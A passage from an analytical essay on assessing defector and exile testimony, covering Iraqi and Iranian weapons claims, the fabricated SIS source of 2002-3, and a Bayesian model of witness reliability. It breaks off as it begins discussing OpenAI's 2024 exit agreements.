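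Kamel's remark about Hamza was a former boss's judgement of an employee's character. He did not say he had caught Hamza forging the document, and had just suggested that a foreign intelligence service, possibly Egypt's, had produced it. He gave no example of a lie Hamza had told, about the document or anything else.

Kamel was well placed to know some things about Hamza. He confirmed that Hamza had worked for him, said that Hamza's office was in a design centre opposite the Rasheed Hotel, and said that Hamza had "consulted with me but could not deliver anything". If this is right, Hamza did have access to the program but probably played a smaller role in it than an American audience would have assumed. Investigators could have checked these details against personnel records or with other scientists.

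Kamel's insult is much weaker evidence against Hamza. Kamel wanted Western support and had reason to discredit a rival source on a program Kamel had run. If Hamza had described the crash bomb project, which Iraq had admitted but Kamel denied, Kamel might have called him a liar for telling the truth. Hamza turned out to be wrong about Iraq's nuclear work after 1994, but Kamel could not have known in 1995 what Hamza would tell senators in 2002.

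### Natanz and Arak

The National Council of Resistance of Iran is closely tied to the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, the council's spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, accused Iran of secretly developing nuclear weapons and named two "top secret" sites under construction at Natanz and Arak, where front companies were procuring nuclear equipment and material (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2012).

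The council had the locations right, but it described Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant there, with gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the isotope a bomb needs. This was much more alarming than what the council had described. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published satellite photographs of the site and argued that it was probably a centrifuge plant. According to *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007), Corey Hinderstein, an analyst at the institute, was the first to say so publicly.

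American agencies had identified the sites earlier. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis quotes a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had suspected for about a year, from satellite pictures and purchasing records, that there was an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. They also said the United States had given the IAEA the sites' exact coordinates about six months before, which would have been shortly before the press conference.

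Intelligence agencies often say they already knew what exile groups revealed. In 2004 Tenet called it "flat wrong" that Natanz had surprised US intelligence, and the following year unnamed American officials told Newsweek that they had known of all the council's major revelations beforehand. Such claims are somewhat suspect because they were made after the event. Hibbs's article is better evidence because it appeared within months. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, who had no reason to make the CIA look good, also confirmed the six-month date to the Associated Press.

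It is less certain that the council got its information from an intelligence service. Lewis believes that somebody leaked it, and treats the mistake about the plant's purpose as a sign that the council had garbled second-hand material. The timing makes this plausible. But the same mistake could have come from a genuine Iranian source, such as a builder or a purchasing clerk, who knew the site was secret and nuclear but not what it would contain. A leaker who had the American analysis would also have known that Natanz was for enrichment, and would have had little reason to leave that out except to protect the source.

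Carnegie Endowment (2013) raises a similar possibility about a later claim that Iran was building another underground nuclear site. The council's allies had not identified a specific nuclear purpose for the site, and the commentary suggests they may have been getting information from people connected with foreign intelligence agencies. If so, an agency that counted the claim as support for its own suspicions would be relying on circular reporting.

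The IAEA's ElBaradei visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant where Iran had begun to install centrifuges, with a far larger enrichment plant under construction. This physical evidence settled the main question about the site, regardless of who had first disclosed it. But it did not confirm the council's accusation that Iran was making weapons, because an enrichment plant can also produce fuel for power reactors.

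Even if the council discovered nothing, its public revelations led to one of the most intensive series of inspections in the IAEA's history, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt. American officials had known about Natanz for months, but that had not led to such inspections.

### Lavizan-3

The council's reputation grew as a result. On 24 February 2015, while Iran and six world powers were negotiating limits on its nuclear program, Jafarzadeh announced another secret site. AFP's *Iran opposition unveils 'secret' Tehran nuclear site* (2015) reports that he claimed Iran was developing advanced centrifuges at "Lavizan-3", on a military base in the suburbs of Tehran, and offered Google Maps satellite images as evidence.

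The claim was very specific. According to Fox News' *Iran conducts naval drills against aircraft carrier replica*, the council described a lift leading down to a 650-foot tunnel and four halls up to 164 feet underground. It also showed a photograph, which it said had been smuggled out, of a foot-thick, lead-lined door. The Washington Free Beacon's *Group* reported that the council claimed to have corroborated all this with multiple sources over many years. But the council did not identify them, so outsiders could not tell whether they were independent of one another.

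The next day, at a hearing covered by The Washington Times (2015), Congressman Brad Sherman told Secretary of State John Kerry that the MEK "told the world about the Iranian nuclear program". Kerry replied that American officials knew of Lavizan-3 but that nobody had yet shown it to be nuclear. Sherman was treating Natanz as a reason to take Lavizan-3 seriously. That reasoning makes sense if the council's own network found Natanz, but if somebody leaked the information to the council, the discovery is weak evidence about the quality of its sources in 2015.

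Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, used public satellite images to check the Lavizan-3 claim. He was a doctoral student at the time and needed no secret information.

| What he looked for | What he found | How the claim might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Power for centrifuges | No substation or high-voltage lines | A small research hall needs less power than a full plant |
| Warm air from underground | No melted patches in winter snow | Iran could vent the air through buildings, though he thought these too small |
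| A way in for trucks | No tunnel entrance for vehicles | Experiments need few deliveries |
| Vehicles on the grounds | None in more than a dozen images over ten years | A dozen images could miss occasional deliveries |
| Signs of digging | The ground looked untouched since 2004 | Workers could have tunnelled in from elsewhere |
| A reason for the lead lining | Uranium mainly gives off alpha particles, which paper can stop | The door might have had another purpose |

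Several of these checks work best against a large enrichment plant, and Baxter acknowledged that an experimental site would be different. The undisturbed ground is stronger evidence against the claim. The council said the site had been active since 2008, and digging four large halls after 2004 would have meant removing a great deal of earth. The door was supposed to be the most vivid proof, but it was the weakest, because uranium centrifuges do not need such shielding and a heavy door would be normal in a building that stores blank passports.

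Iran maintained that the site made identity documents. In his introduction to Baxter's analysis, Lewis says that he and a colleague, Paul-Anton Krüger, found a recent visitor who confirmed this. Lewis does not name the visitor, who presumably could not have ruled out a hidden floor. Still, the visitor's account and the satellite images were independent, and together they made the council's story very unlikely.

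In a statement reposted as *Iran regime's hysteric reaction to NCRI* (2015), the council still insisted that the door came from one of the underground halls and demanded that the IAEA inspect the site immediately. It also accused Iran of stalling so that it could destroy the evidence.

### What a strong motive shows

An exile organisation's aims help to predict which claims it will publicise. If the council had learned that a suspicious building in Tehran printed passports, it would have had no reason to call a press conference. Readers can therefore infer little from a run of accusations about how many innocent sites such an organisation came across. Its aims also help to predict when it will make accusations. During negotiations it opposes, it may simply publicise whichever accusation it has available that month.

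As with individual defectors, the council's motive is not enough to determine whether a particular claim is true. It wanted to bring down the Iranian government, but it was right about Natanz in August 2002. Its past accuracy is not enough either, because its 2015 claim about Lavizan-3 was probably wrong.

Asking what an exile organisation would lose if its claim were false helps in judging that claim. The Iraqi National Congress could pass on a doubtful story about mobile laboratories at little risk in 2002, since nobody could check it without access to Iraq. Once an invasion was likely, its desire to be rid of Saddam gave it a reason to be accurate about other things, because errors could get American troops or Iraqi civilians killed. Orton reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency found the Congress's information "highly useful" for locating hospitals so that bombs would not hit them,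 and largely accurate on Saddam's internal security services.

The council's demand for an inspection of Lavizan-3 carried less of that risk than it appears to, because the council had already said that Iran was trying to destroy the evidence. If inspectors had found an ordinary passport office, the council could have claimed that they had come too late.

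## A British source accepted before he was tested, 2002 to 2003

In September 2002, Sir Richard Dearlove, chief of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6), briefed Prime Minister Tony Blair on a new source who said Iraq was speeding up production of chemical and biological weapons. SIS could take such claims straight to the prime minister, whereas the Iraqi National Congress needed journalists and sympathetic officials to get its witnesses heard. SIS had barely begun to test the source, and it later concluded that he had lied from the outset.

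Two official inquiries examined the case. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) includes a study of how SIS checked its sources. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), under Sir John Chilcot, published much more of what SIS officers wrote at the time. Chilcot had also sat on Butler's committee, so the inquiries' agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

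### The report of 11 September

SIS was in contact only with an intermediary, who said he was passing on what an Iraqi official had told him. The official supposedly worked in the chemical weapons program.

According to the report SIS issued on 11 September, the regime had demanded faster production. Senior staff were working seven days a week and ignoring safety measures that had been normal in the 1980s. Iraq had built more plants than its trusted staff could run, and it was making anthrax at a separate site. About two weeks earlier, the plants had received an order to stop work, decontaminate their machinery and send the banned substances to storage, because inspectors might be coming. This last claim made the story very hard to disprove, since clean, idle factories would have matched the source's account.

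SIS described the informant as "a new source on trial with direct access". "On trial" was a fair warning, and more honest than the DIA's description of the Congress's major as reliable. But the report did not make clear that the phrase described two people, an intermediary who was on trial and an official with direct access whom SIS had never met.

Dearlove personally approved the list of twelve officials who would receive the report. He had mentioned it to Sir David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, the day before SIS issued it. On 11 September he telephoned John Scarlett, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the agreed assessments for British ministers. According to notes of the call, Dearlove spoke of "phenomenal access" and of a CD "with everything in it", and expected more material in three to four weeks. Scarlett asked whether the source definitely had the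 access, and Dearlove said yes.

The next day Dearlove and a colleague briefed Blair. Dearlove told the Butler Review that he had stressed the source's potential but also said that the source was unproven. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, who was in the room, wrote in his diary that SIS was "confident this stuff was real" and recorded no warning about the source. His entry suggests that the confidence made more of an impression than the caveat, though a diary can easily leave a caveat out.

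### The objections to the dossier

Scarlett was then overseeing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons, which the government published on 24 September. In a draft foreword, Blair said he believed intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

The government's main experts on such weapons worked in the Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence. Brian Jones, who headed its branch for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, thought Iraq had probably continued to make chemical agents. But he wrote on 19 September that he had seen no intelligence that "shows" it had. His chemical weapons specialist wrote the next day that the evidence justified saying only that Iraq had "probably" done so.

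Neither man had read the new report. At a drafting meeting on 17 September, an SIS officer had told their colleagues that very sensitive new intelligence supported the dossier's wording. The analysts were not allowed to see the report, which made it hard for them to challenge it.

Their superiors could have insisted that the experts read it. Instead, by their own later accounts to the Iraq Inquiry, each relied on somebody else:

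| Official | Had he read the report? | What he assumed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Roper, Jones's director | No | An SIS officer had assured him that both of his superiors had seen it |
| Tony Cragg, deputy head of Defence Intelligence | No | He understood that others considered it reliable, and did not take Jones's objection to Scarlett |
| Joe French, head of Defence Intelligence | Yes | He expected the experts to have been given the background, if not the report itself |
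| John Scarlett | Yes | He believed the Defence Intelligence Staff had been shown it |

The assurance Roper received was therefore wrong about Cragg. Roper and Cragg both deferred to a report that neither had read. The two people who had read it thought the specialists were being consulted.

Dearlove later insisted that nothing from the new source was in the dossier. This was true in the narrow sense that the dossier contained none of the details, which he had told Scarlett were too risky to publish. But Scarlett acknowledged that the report had influenced the dossier. An SIS officer wrote in an internal note in April 2003 that the report had been used to "give assurance" to the judgement that Iraq had continued chemical production after 1998. Campbell wrote in his diary that Dearlove said the government could use some of the material "through assertion". This protected the source, but readers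 of the dossier got a firm judgement without being told that a new, untested source had supported it.

The Butler Review found that the report had a major effect on the certainty of the dossier's statements about production. The Iraq Inquiry agreed that the dossier's assessment of chemical weapons production was stronger than the intelligence justified, and named the report as a factor.

Jones's team might not have caught the lie, because a chemist can test little in claims about working hours and surplus factories. But the analysts could have asked how SIS knew any of this and argued that one report from a new source was a poor reason to drop the word "probably".

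### The glass spheres

SIS issued a second report from the same chain on 23 September, too late to affect the dossier. According to the report, a site called Al-Yarmuk had produced the nerve agents VX, sarin and soman and loaded them into containers that included "linked hollow glass spheres".

In early October someone pointed out to SIS that chemical munitions do not usually contain glass, and that the film *The Rock* had inaccurately shown nerve agent in glass beads or spheres. Iraq had also struggled in the 1980s to get a key ingredient for soman.

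Neither point proved the report false. SIS knew of some precedents for glass containers, and Iraq could have found a supplier since the 1980s. But the film offered a simple possible explanation for the odd detail, and a debriefer would normally want to ask the source about it quickly. SIS decided to wait until the source delivered more material before pursuing the question.

On 27 September, Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, asked what motivated the source and whether he was genuine. Dearlove answered "money and ideology" and "yes". By November the promised material was late, and SIS was giving it the highest priority.

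Ministers wanted it even more in December, when Blair was looking for proof that Iraq's declaration to the UN was false. Dearlove put the chance of producing a defector or a "smoking gun" at about 20%. Manning wrote to Blair that they should go "flat out" to find a defector or evidence at a site, and Blair replied "absolutely". On 19 December Straw asked Dearlove whether the source was likely to produce "silver bullet intelligence" for the inspectors. SIS officers had already begun to wonder whether the intermediary had made up some or all of his dealings with the official.

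### What SIS learned and whom it told

| Date | What SIS knew | What others heard |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | The intermediary might have invented his account | Dearlove told Straw that the outcome was "in the balance" and that the official existed, but might not have written up the intelligence as claimed |
| Mid-February 2003 | The intermediary had been lying for some time | SIS did not tell the prime minister's office or others |
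| Early March 2003 | There was no further material | SIS did not pass this on either |
| 1 to 3 April 2003 | It still had not reached the official | Scarlett asked about the sourcing and learned that contact with the intermediary had ceased, but not that SIS doubted the reporting chain |
| June 2003 | The official denied supplying any of the information | SIS withdrew the reports on 29 July |

About a month before the invasion of Iraq, SIS discovered that its source had been lying, but the people he had helped to convince went to war without finding out. They included Blair, who had heard about the source in person from the head of SIS. Learning of the lie might not have changed their minds about the war, since they had other reasons to think Iraq was armed.

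The reissue of the reports on 3 April is even harder to defend. Seven weeks after it caught the intermediary lying, SIS combined his two reports into one and sent it to more readers. An SIS officer reasoned that the service could not yet discount the contents because it had not spoken to the official. SIS did tell readers of the new version that it could not fully verify the details, and that the glass spheres were "remarkably similar" to the weapon in *The Rock*. These caveats were an improvement, but the senior officials who had received the September reports did not get the new version, and the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had told them about the film before the reissue.

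SIS also wrote that there had been "collateral" for much of the material. For example, it noted that the story of workers taking extra risks matched what UN inspectors had seen of Iraqi working practices. But anyone who knew how Iraqi plants had operated in the 1980s could have invented that story.

When SIS finally met the official in June, it learned that he had worked on chemical weapons before 1991 and then helped destroy them. If SIS had reached him in 2002, he might have told it much the same thing that Hussein Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995. The BBC's *Chilcot report* calls him "the agent", which treats him and the intermediary as one person, as the label on the original report had done.

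The official's denial, like those of Curveball's supposed colleagues, would have been weak evidence by itself. But SIS already knew that the intermediary had lied to it, and it had never had any other route to the official, so its conclusion that the intermediary had fabricated the reports was sound.

SIS then withdrew the reports themselves, which the DIA had not done with those from the Congress's major. Its memorandum went to most of the original recipients, including the offices of the foreign and defence secretaries, but not to the prime minister's office or that of the chancellor, Gordon Brown, whose private secretary had received the second report. SIS added that discrediting the chain did "not necessarily invalidate" what the reports contained. Any fabricated report can be correct by chance, but a reader might have taken the statement as permission to go on believing these.

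More than a year later, in September 2004, the service also withdrew Curveball's reporting and reporting from the chain of sources behind the dossier's claim that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes.

### Pressure to produce

SIS had few sources on Iraqi weapons, and from mid-2002 it was trying to increase its coverage. Ministers had asked for evidence, and a man who promised a CD with everything on it was the kind of source SIS needed. Like the BND with Curveball, SIS could gain standing with an important customer if its source was genuine.

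The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Dearlove's personal intervention, and its urgency, gave added weight to a report that nobody had properly evaluated. An official who hears about a source from the head of the service will naturally assume that the service has checked the source. And once the chief has told the prime minister that a source could be a breakthrough, his officers will find it harder to report that the source has nothing to offer.

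Dearlove rejected the criticism that he had gone to ministers too soon. He told the inquiry that SIS could not "sit on something as potentially important" in the middle of a crisis, and that a minister's office would soon have telephoned about the report anyway. He also said that Manning had asked him to give Blair a flavour of what was happening on the ground. This is a reasonable defence of issuing the report, but it does not explain why SIS kept it from the experts. Protecting a new source was a legitimate aim, but Campbell, whose job was presentation, heard SIS describe the source's background while Jones could not read what the source had said. The Butler Review found no evidence of an insuperable obstacle to showing the report to Jones's team.

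### How source checking had weakened

SIS once had "Production" teams, which ran sources and produced reports, and separate "Requirements" officers, who independently checked the quality of the reporting. A witness told the Butler Review that SIS had merged the two functions in the mid-1990s, partly to save staff. A single team leader became responsible for the whole output, so the officer checking a report now worked for someone who needed to produce results. SIS also moved experienced people into operations and increasingly filled the checking posts with junior officers, who were less able to challenge a case.

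A second witness gave a similar account and added that SIS had too few experienced officers working on the Middle East and on weapons proliferation. The witness thought the service had graded some sources with dubious motives as more reliable than they were.

Dearlove told the review that the merger was meant to make operational teams responsible for the accuracy of their intelligence as well as for obtaining it. A team held responsible for its mistakes may be more careful, but the arrangement depends on discovering mistakes before the next demand for results. In this case the demand came within days, while the mistake took months to establish.

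He also said that SIS had introduced a tough new evaluation process between 1999 and 2001, but lacked the staff to apply it to every case at once. He conceded that the service had not fully applied it in one case, and blamed a lack of experience and expert resources, and "pressure on the Service to produce". He said it was hard to put officers who could obtain intelligence into checking posts when customers wanted more intelligence. He did not accept that the checking function had diminished, and said raw recruits could not issue reports without consulting more experienced colleagues.

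The review accepted part of this. It found that the procedures had worked well on other countries, and that the Iraqi regime's brutality made good sources very hard to recruit. But it concluded that weak checking and thin staffing were partly why so many reports on Iraq had failed. It also concluded that the shortage of sources and the urgency of the work had led SIS to give untried agents more credence than usual. Two other main SIS sources, still considered reliable after the post-war checks, had given a less worrying picture of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons.

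The internal papers that the Iraq Inquiry later published support the witnesses. On 3 July 2003 a Requirements officer wrote that SIS had to withdraw the reports, but should make sure that the withdrawal did not spread scepticism about its other reporting on chemical weapons, "particularly in the absence of a convincing CW find". Widespread scepticism was justified by then, and part of a checking officer's job should have been to encourage it where it was due.

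An independent checker might not have stopped the report in September 2002. The service's own technical experts had preliminarily concluded that SIS should issue it, and a checker would have had to challenge a case that the chief was personally promoting. The reorganisation probably did more harm afterwards. Officers had serious doubts by December and proof of lying by February, but nobody with a separate duty to the report's readers made sure those readers knew.

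## How far a report should change a belief

A single report from an untested source helped keep the word "probably" out of Britain's dossier on Iraq. Bayes's rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how much such a report should change a belief. The rule depends on judgements about the source that it can't supply, but it exposes some mistakes that are hard to see in ordinary prose, including one that conscientious analysts make. The figures for witnesses below are illustrations, not estimates for any real person.

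### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1, and a claim with a 50% chance has even odds. To take account of a new report, multiply the old odds by the report's likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a defector is three times as likely to describe germ trucks if they exist as he is if they don't. His report has a ratio of 3, which raises a 50% probability that the trucks exist to 75%, and a 10% probability to 25%. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 makes the claim less likely. For example, a failed search for hidden trucks has a ratio slightly below 1, because the search would probably fail even if the trucks existed but is more likely to fail if they don't.

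### A simple witness

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) devised a simple model of a scientific instrument that may or may not be reliable. The model also suits witnesses. With probability r, the witness is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise, he asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true.

If the claim is true, he can assert it in two ways: because he is reliable, or because he is unreliable and happens to say it. If the claim is false, only an unreliable witness will assert it. The likelihood ratio is therefore

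(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

A witness is reliable in this sense only if he knows the truth and is willing to tell it. If a debriefer thinks there is an 80% chance that a technician had access to the project, and a 75% chance that he is honest if he did, then r is 0.6. Suppose also that an unreliable technician would probably allege weapons because his questioners want to hear it, so a is 0.8. His report is then about 2.9 times as likely if the weapons exist (0.92) as if they don't (0.32). It raises even odds to 74%, a substantial change that still leaves about a one in four chance that the weapons don't exist.

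This assumes that the technician reports on the weapons program itself. More often he reports something that might indicate one, such as a fermenter in a locked hall. Bovens and Hartmann's model accounts for this indirect evidence. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at 50%, r and a are both one half, and the indicator has a 75% chance of being present if the hypothesis is true and a 25% chance if it is false. The report raises the hypothesis's probability to only 62.5%. A direct report on the hypothesis, with the same starting probability and the same r and a, would have raised it to 75%.

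### More reports and more witnesses

When two witnesses are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two technicians like the one above have a combined ratio of 8.3, which raises a probability of 50% to 89%. But the second adds much less if he may have got the story from the first. If there is a 50% chance that he is repeating it, the combined ratio is about 4.2.

| Evidence, with r = 0.6 and a = 0.8 | Likelihood ratio | Claim that began at 50% | Claim that began at 10% |
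|---|---|---|---|
| One report from one witness | 2.9 | 74% | 24% |
| One report each from two independent witnesses | 8.3 | 89% | 48% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that the second repeats the first | 4.2 | 81% | 32% |
| A hundred reports from one witness who, if unreliable, always keeps to his story | 2.9 | 74% | 24% |

The last row applies to a case like Curveball's, in which one man supplied about a hundred reports. Once a source has told his handlers that the trucks exist, he will say so again whether he is lying or honest, so repeating the claim has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Later reports may still be worth collecting, because a liar can slip up or add a detail that investigators can check.

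In Bovens and Hartmann's model, by contrast, a second matching report from the same source always adds some support, because an unreliable source answers at random each time. A source with an 80% chance of saying yes at random would almost never do so a hundred times in a row, so with the figures above, a hundred matching reports would give a ratio of about 7 billion. Random answering is a reasonable assumption for a faulty sensor, but not for a man who remembers what he said last time. Claveau's 2013 model, as described by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, is closer to a determined fabricator, because its biased source gives a positive report whatever the truth is.

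The assumption about random answers also explains one of Bovens and Hartmann's stranger findings, that two matching reports from one source can support a hypothesis more strongly than matching reports from two independent sources. In one example, where r and a are both 0.2, two reports from a single source raise the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 80%, while one report from each of two sources raises it to 77%. This happens because a source that seldom says yes at random becomes much more believable when it says yes twice. The advantage disappears if unreliable sources keep their stories consistent.

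Another of their findings applies more readily to interviews. A witness who says yes to two different questions can leave the main hypothesis less probable than if he had answered only one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the witness is reliable (r = 0.5) and a 90% chance that an unreliable witness says yes to any question (a = 0.9). A debriefer asks about two unusual pieces of equipment, each with a 30% chance of being present if there is a weapons program and a 10% chance if there isn't. The first yes raises the probability of a program from 50% to 55%, but the second lowers it to 52%. Both pieces of equipment are unlikely to be present, while an unreliable witness would probably say yes twice, so the two answers are mainly evidence that the witness says yes regardless of the truth.

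Agreement between witnesses affects how far to trust each of them. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, describes witnesses who report the colours of balls drawn from a box of unknown contents. After two witnesses report white, the reader should be about 95% confident in each. If a third then reports black, confidence in each of the first two falls to 83%, and confidence in the third is only 76%, although all three were equally likely to lie at the start. Siding with the majority is reasonable here because the witnesses are independent. If an exile group had coached the first two, the same reasoning would lead the reader to trust an honest dissenter too little.

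### Trusting a source because he fits expectations

A report should also change what its readers think of the source. If h is the probability of the claim before the report, the probability that the witness is reliable afterwards is

hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

If the witness initially has a 60% chance of being reliable (r = 0.6), and an unreliable witness would have an 80% chance of making the claim (a = 0.8), then after he makes it the probability that he is reliable is 48% for a reader who began at 50% on the claim, but 63% for one who began at 90%. The first reader trusts him less because an unreliable witness would very probably make the claim, whereas a reliable one would make it only if it were true. The second reader trusts him more because she already expected the claim to be true, so she thinks a reliable witness would very probably make it too. In this model, trust rises only if the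 reader initially thought the claim more probable than a, here 80%.

So far neither reader has made a mistake. People seem to revise their trust in roughly this way. In experiments, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how trust in a source changes after it makes an unlikely claim.

It is a mistake to treat the gain in trust as further support for the claim. The reader who began at 90% had odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 2.9 gives about 26 to 1, or 96%, which already accounts for everything she knows about the witness's reliability. If she then notices that he seems more trustworthy and weighs his report again with r at 63%, she counts her initial belief twice, once in her starting odds and again through her trust in him.

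Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. People use what an expert says to judge his credibility, then use that judgment to weigh the same statements. Pre-screening can help explain why people who disagree about the world also disagree about whom to trust. In the example, everyone should give the report a ratio of 2.9. A pre-screener who began 90% confident in the claim would use 3.1, while one who began 10% confident would cut r to 16% and use 1.2.

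The difference between 2.9 and 3.1 hardly matters to a reader who already believes the claim. She makes a larger error if the witness repeats his story and she treats the repetition as a new report from a more trustworthy man. Her odds then rise from 26 to 1 to about 80 to 1, and her remaining doubt falls from 3.7% to 1.2%, even though a consistent fabricator would also have repeated himself. Her trust in him rises again too, so another repetition would count for even more.

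This helps explain how analysts of Iraq became so confident in someone who told them what they already believed. They had good reason to find his story more plausible than a surprising one, but they should have counted that plausibility in their starting odds, not as evidence he had added.

People also judge sources by agreement in other settings. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, Güngör found that sharing an expert's political views had more than twice the effect on trust that credentials had. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their view on abortion as much as a medical doctor whose view they didn't know. The study concerned political loyalty, not the plausibility of a factual claim, so it does not show that intelligence analysts make this mistake.

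A reader who comes to trust a witness more can reasonably give more weight to what that witness says on an unrelated subject. But the added trust is only as sound as the expectation that produced it. The reader who gave the claim a 90% chance of being true may have been wrong, and she would then carry her error into the next subject.

### Motive and statements against interest

In this model, a motive to make a particular claim mainly raises a, the chance that an unreliable witness would make it. For the technician who wants asylum, a is 0.8 for alleging weapons and therefore 0.2 for denying them. With the same r, his allegation has a ratio of 2.9 and a denial would have a ratio of 8.5, so his testimony would be much stronger evidence if it went against his interest.

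It is hard to judge which claims serve a witness's interests, as with a denial such as Kamel's. If he would gain by alleging weapons, an unreliable version of him would seldom deny them, so a is again 0.2 and the ratio is 8.5. If he would rather protect his own record by claiming to have destroyed them, a might be 0.7, and the ratio falls to 3.1. An official who had put the chance that the weapons were gone at 10% should have raised it to 49% in the first case and 26% in the second. In either case, the official could reasonably have remained unconvinced, but not have treated the denial as worthless.

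A motive to allege weapons does limited damage to testimony if it affects only a, the chance that an unreliable witness will allege them. Even if a were 1, an allegation would still have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 when r, the chance that the witness is reliable, is 0.6. The same limit applies to an exile organisation that only introduces people who allege weapons. But a strong motive can also lower r, by leading people who would otherwise have told the truth to lie. If r is 0.2 and a is 1, the ratio is only 1.25.

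### Why correct public details prove little

Debriefers often test a witness's story by checking its details. A correct detail raises r only if a fabricator might have gotten it wrong, and the more likely that mistake, the more r rises. In the table below, a reliable witness always gets the detail right, and r starts at 0.6.

| Detail that investigators confirm | Chance that a fabricator gets it right | Probability that the witness is reliable | Ratio of his weapons claim |
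|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Not applicable | 60% | 2.9 |
| The name of a program head whom newspapers have identified | 95% | 61% | 3.0 |
| The layout of a closed building, when half of likely fabricators worked there | 52.5% | 74% | 4.6 |
| The same layout, when fabricators could only guess | 5% | 97% | 38.5 |

Several public details are not much stronger evidence than one, because someone who has read the newspapers may know them all. The value of a private detail, such as the layout of the building, depends on who would most likely have invented the story. If that is an engineer who lost his job at the site, investigators need a detail he would not know.

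Raising r in this way does not count any evidence twice, because investigators learned about the building from something other than the weapons claim. If they had checked the layout against the witness's own earlier reports, a match would show only that he remembered those reports.

A witness's mistake about a public detail can be more informative than a correct answer. Suppose a genuine insider gets the program head's name wrong 1% of the time and a fabricator 5% of the time. A wrong answer then cuts the odds that the witness is genuine to a fifth of what they were, while a right answer raises them by only about 4%.

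### Where the model falls short

The most obvious weakness is that r and a are guesses. If r is 0.4 and a is 0.9, the technician's report has a ratio of 1.7, which raises even odds to 64%. If r is 0.8 and a is 0.6, the ratio is 7.7, which raises even odds to 88%. Reasonable people could defend either pair for an unfamiliar source. Analysts should try several pairs and check whether their conclusion holds, rather than quote 74% as if they had measured it.

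Two people can reason properly and still keep disagreeing because they assign different values to r. A weapons analyst who puts r at 0.6 moves from 50% to 74%, while an operations officer who puts it at 0.1 moves only from 50% to 53%. Both move in the same direction in this model. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that in other models, people who start with different views of their sources can move further apart on the same evidence, even if their opinions about the claim don't bias how they read it. More reports from the same defector may not settle the dispute, so the analyst and the officer would do better to check his background.

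The model also treats a witness as either wholly reliable or wholly unreliable, but real witnesses mix lies with truth and make honest mistakes. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability* that a source in Bovens and Hartmann's model who contradicts himself on the same question cannot be reliable, and the model then gives his reports no weight. That is too harsh on an honest man trying to remember a date from four years ago. Other researchers divide reliability into parts such as truthfulness, bias and accuracy. This would let an analyst distinguish a liar from someone with a poor memory, but the analyst would have to estimate each part separately.

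Reliability can also vary by subject. A scientist may have run an anthrax project but only heard talk about missiles. An analyst might give him an r of 0.9 on anthrax and 0.3 on missiles. If a is 0.8, his claims would have ratios of about 12 on anthrax and 1.5 on missiles. A single grade would undervalue his first-hand knowledge and overvalue what he heard secondhand.

An agent of a hostile service is a different problem because his lies depend on the truth. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he is honest and a 40% chance that he always says the opposite of the truth. His report then has a ratio of only 1.5. If he is more likely to be lying than honest, the ratio falls below 1, and his questioners should become less confident in whatever he says. The simple model cannot represent this because the worst witness it allows makes statements unrelated to the truth.

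Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test whether readers could detect a consistent liar by revising their trust as they went along. In each run, readers received ten reports from one source, whose reliability they initially put at about two thirds. Some revised their trust according to how well each report fitted their current beliefs, and others never changed it. Those who revised it were hardly more accurate, and neither group coped with sources that usually reported the opposite of the truth. Even readers who allowed for systematic lying rarely recognised it, because a reader who starts by trusting a consistent liar comes to believe the lie and then thinks that his later reports fit.

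Telling readers how often the claim was true improved their estimates of the source's reliability, but it helped them less in judging whether the claim was true. When the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false, readers who revised their trust in the source relied so heavily on that frequency that they almost ignored the reports.

Merdes and colleagues distinguish this method from judging a source by outcomes, which means comparing his past statements with what later proved true. Outcomes are much better evidence because they do not depend on what the reader already believed. But a confirmed prediction is weak evidence of reliability if a fabricator would have made it too. With r at 0.6 and a at 0.8, learning for certain that the technician's claim was true would raise the chance that he was reliable only to 65%. Investigators may have no past outcomes to check for a defector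 from a closed program, in which case their first guess about his reliability will keep affecting their conclusions however many reports he gives.

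## Insider statements about AI companies and how they were checked

People who leave AI companies risk much less than Iraqi defectors did, and they can talk to journalists directly instead of through a handler. But outsiders still have trouble checking their accounts, because the company usually holds the records.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

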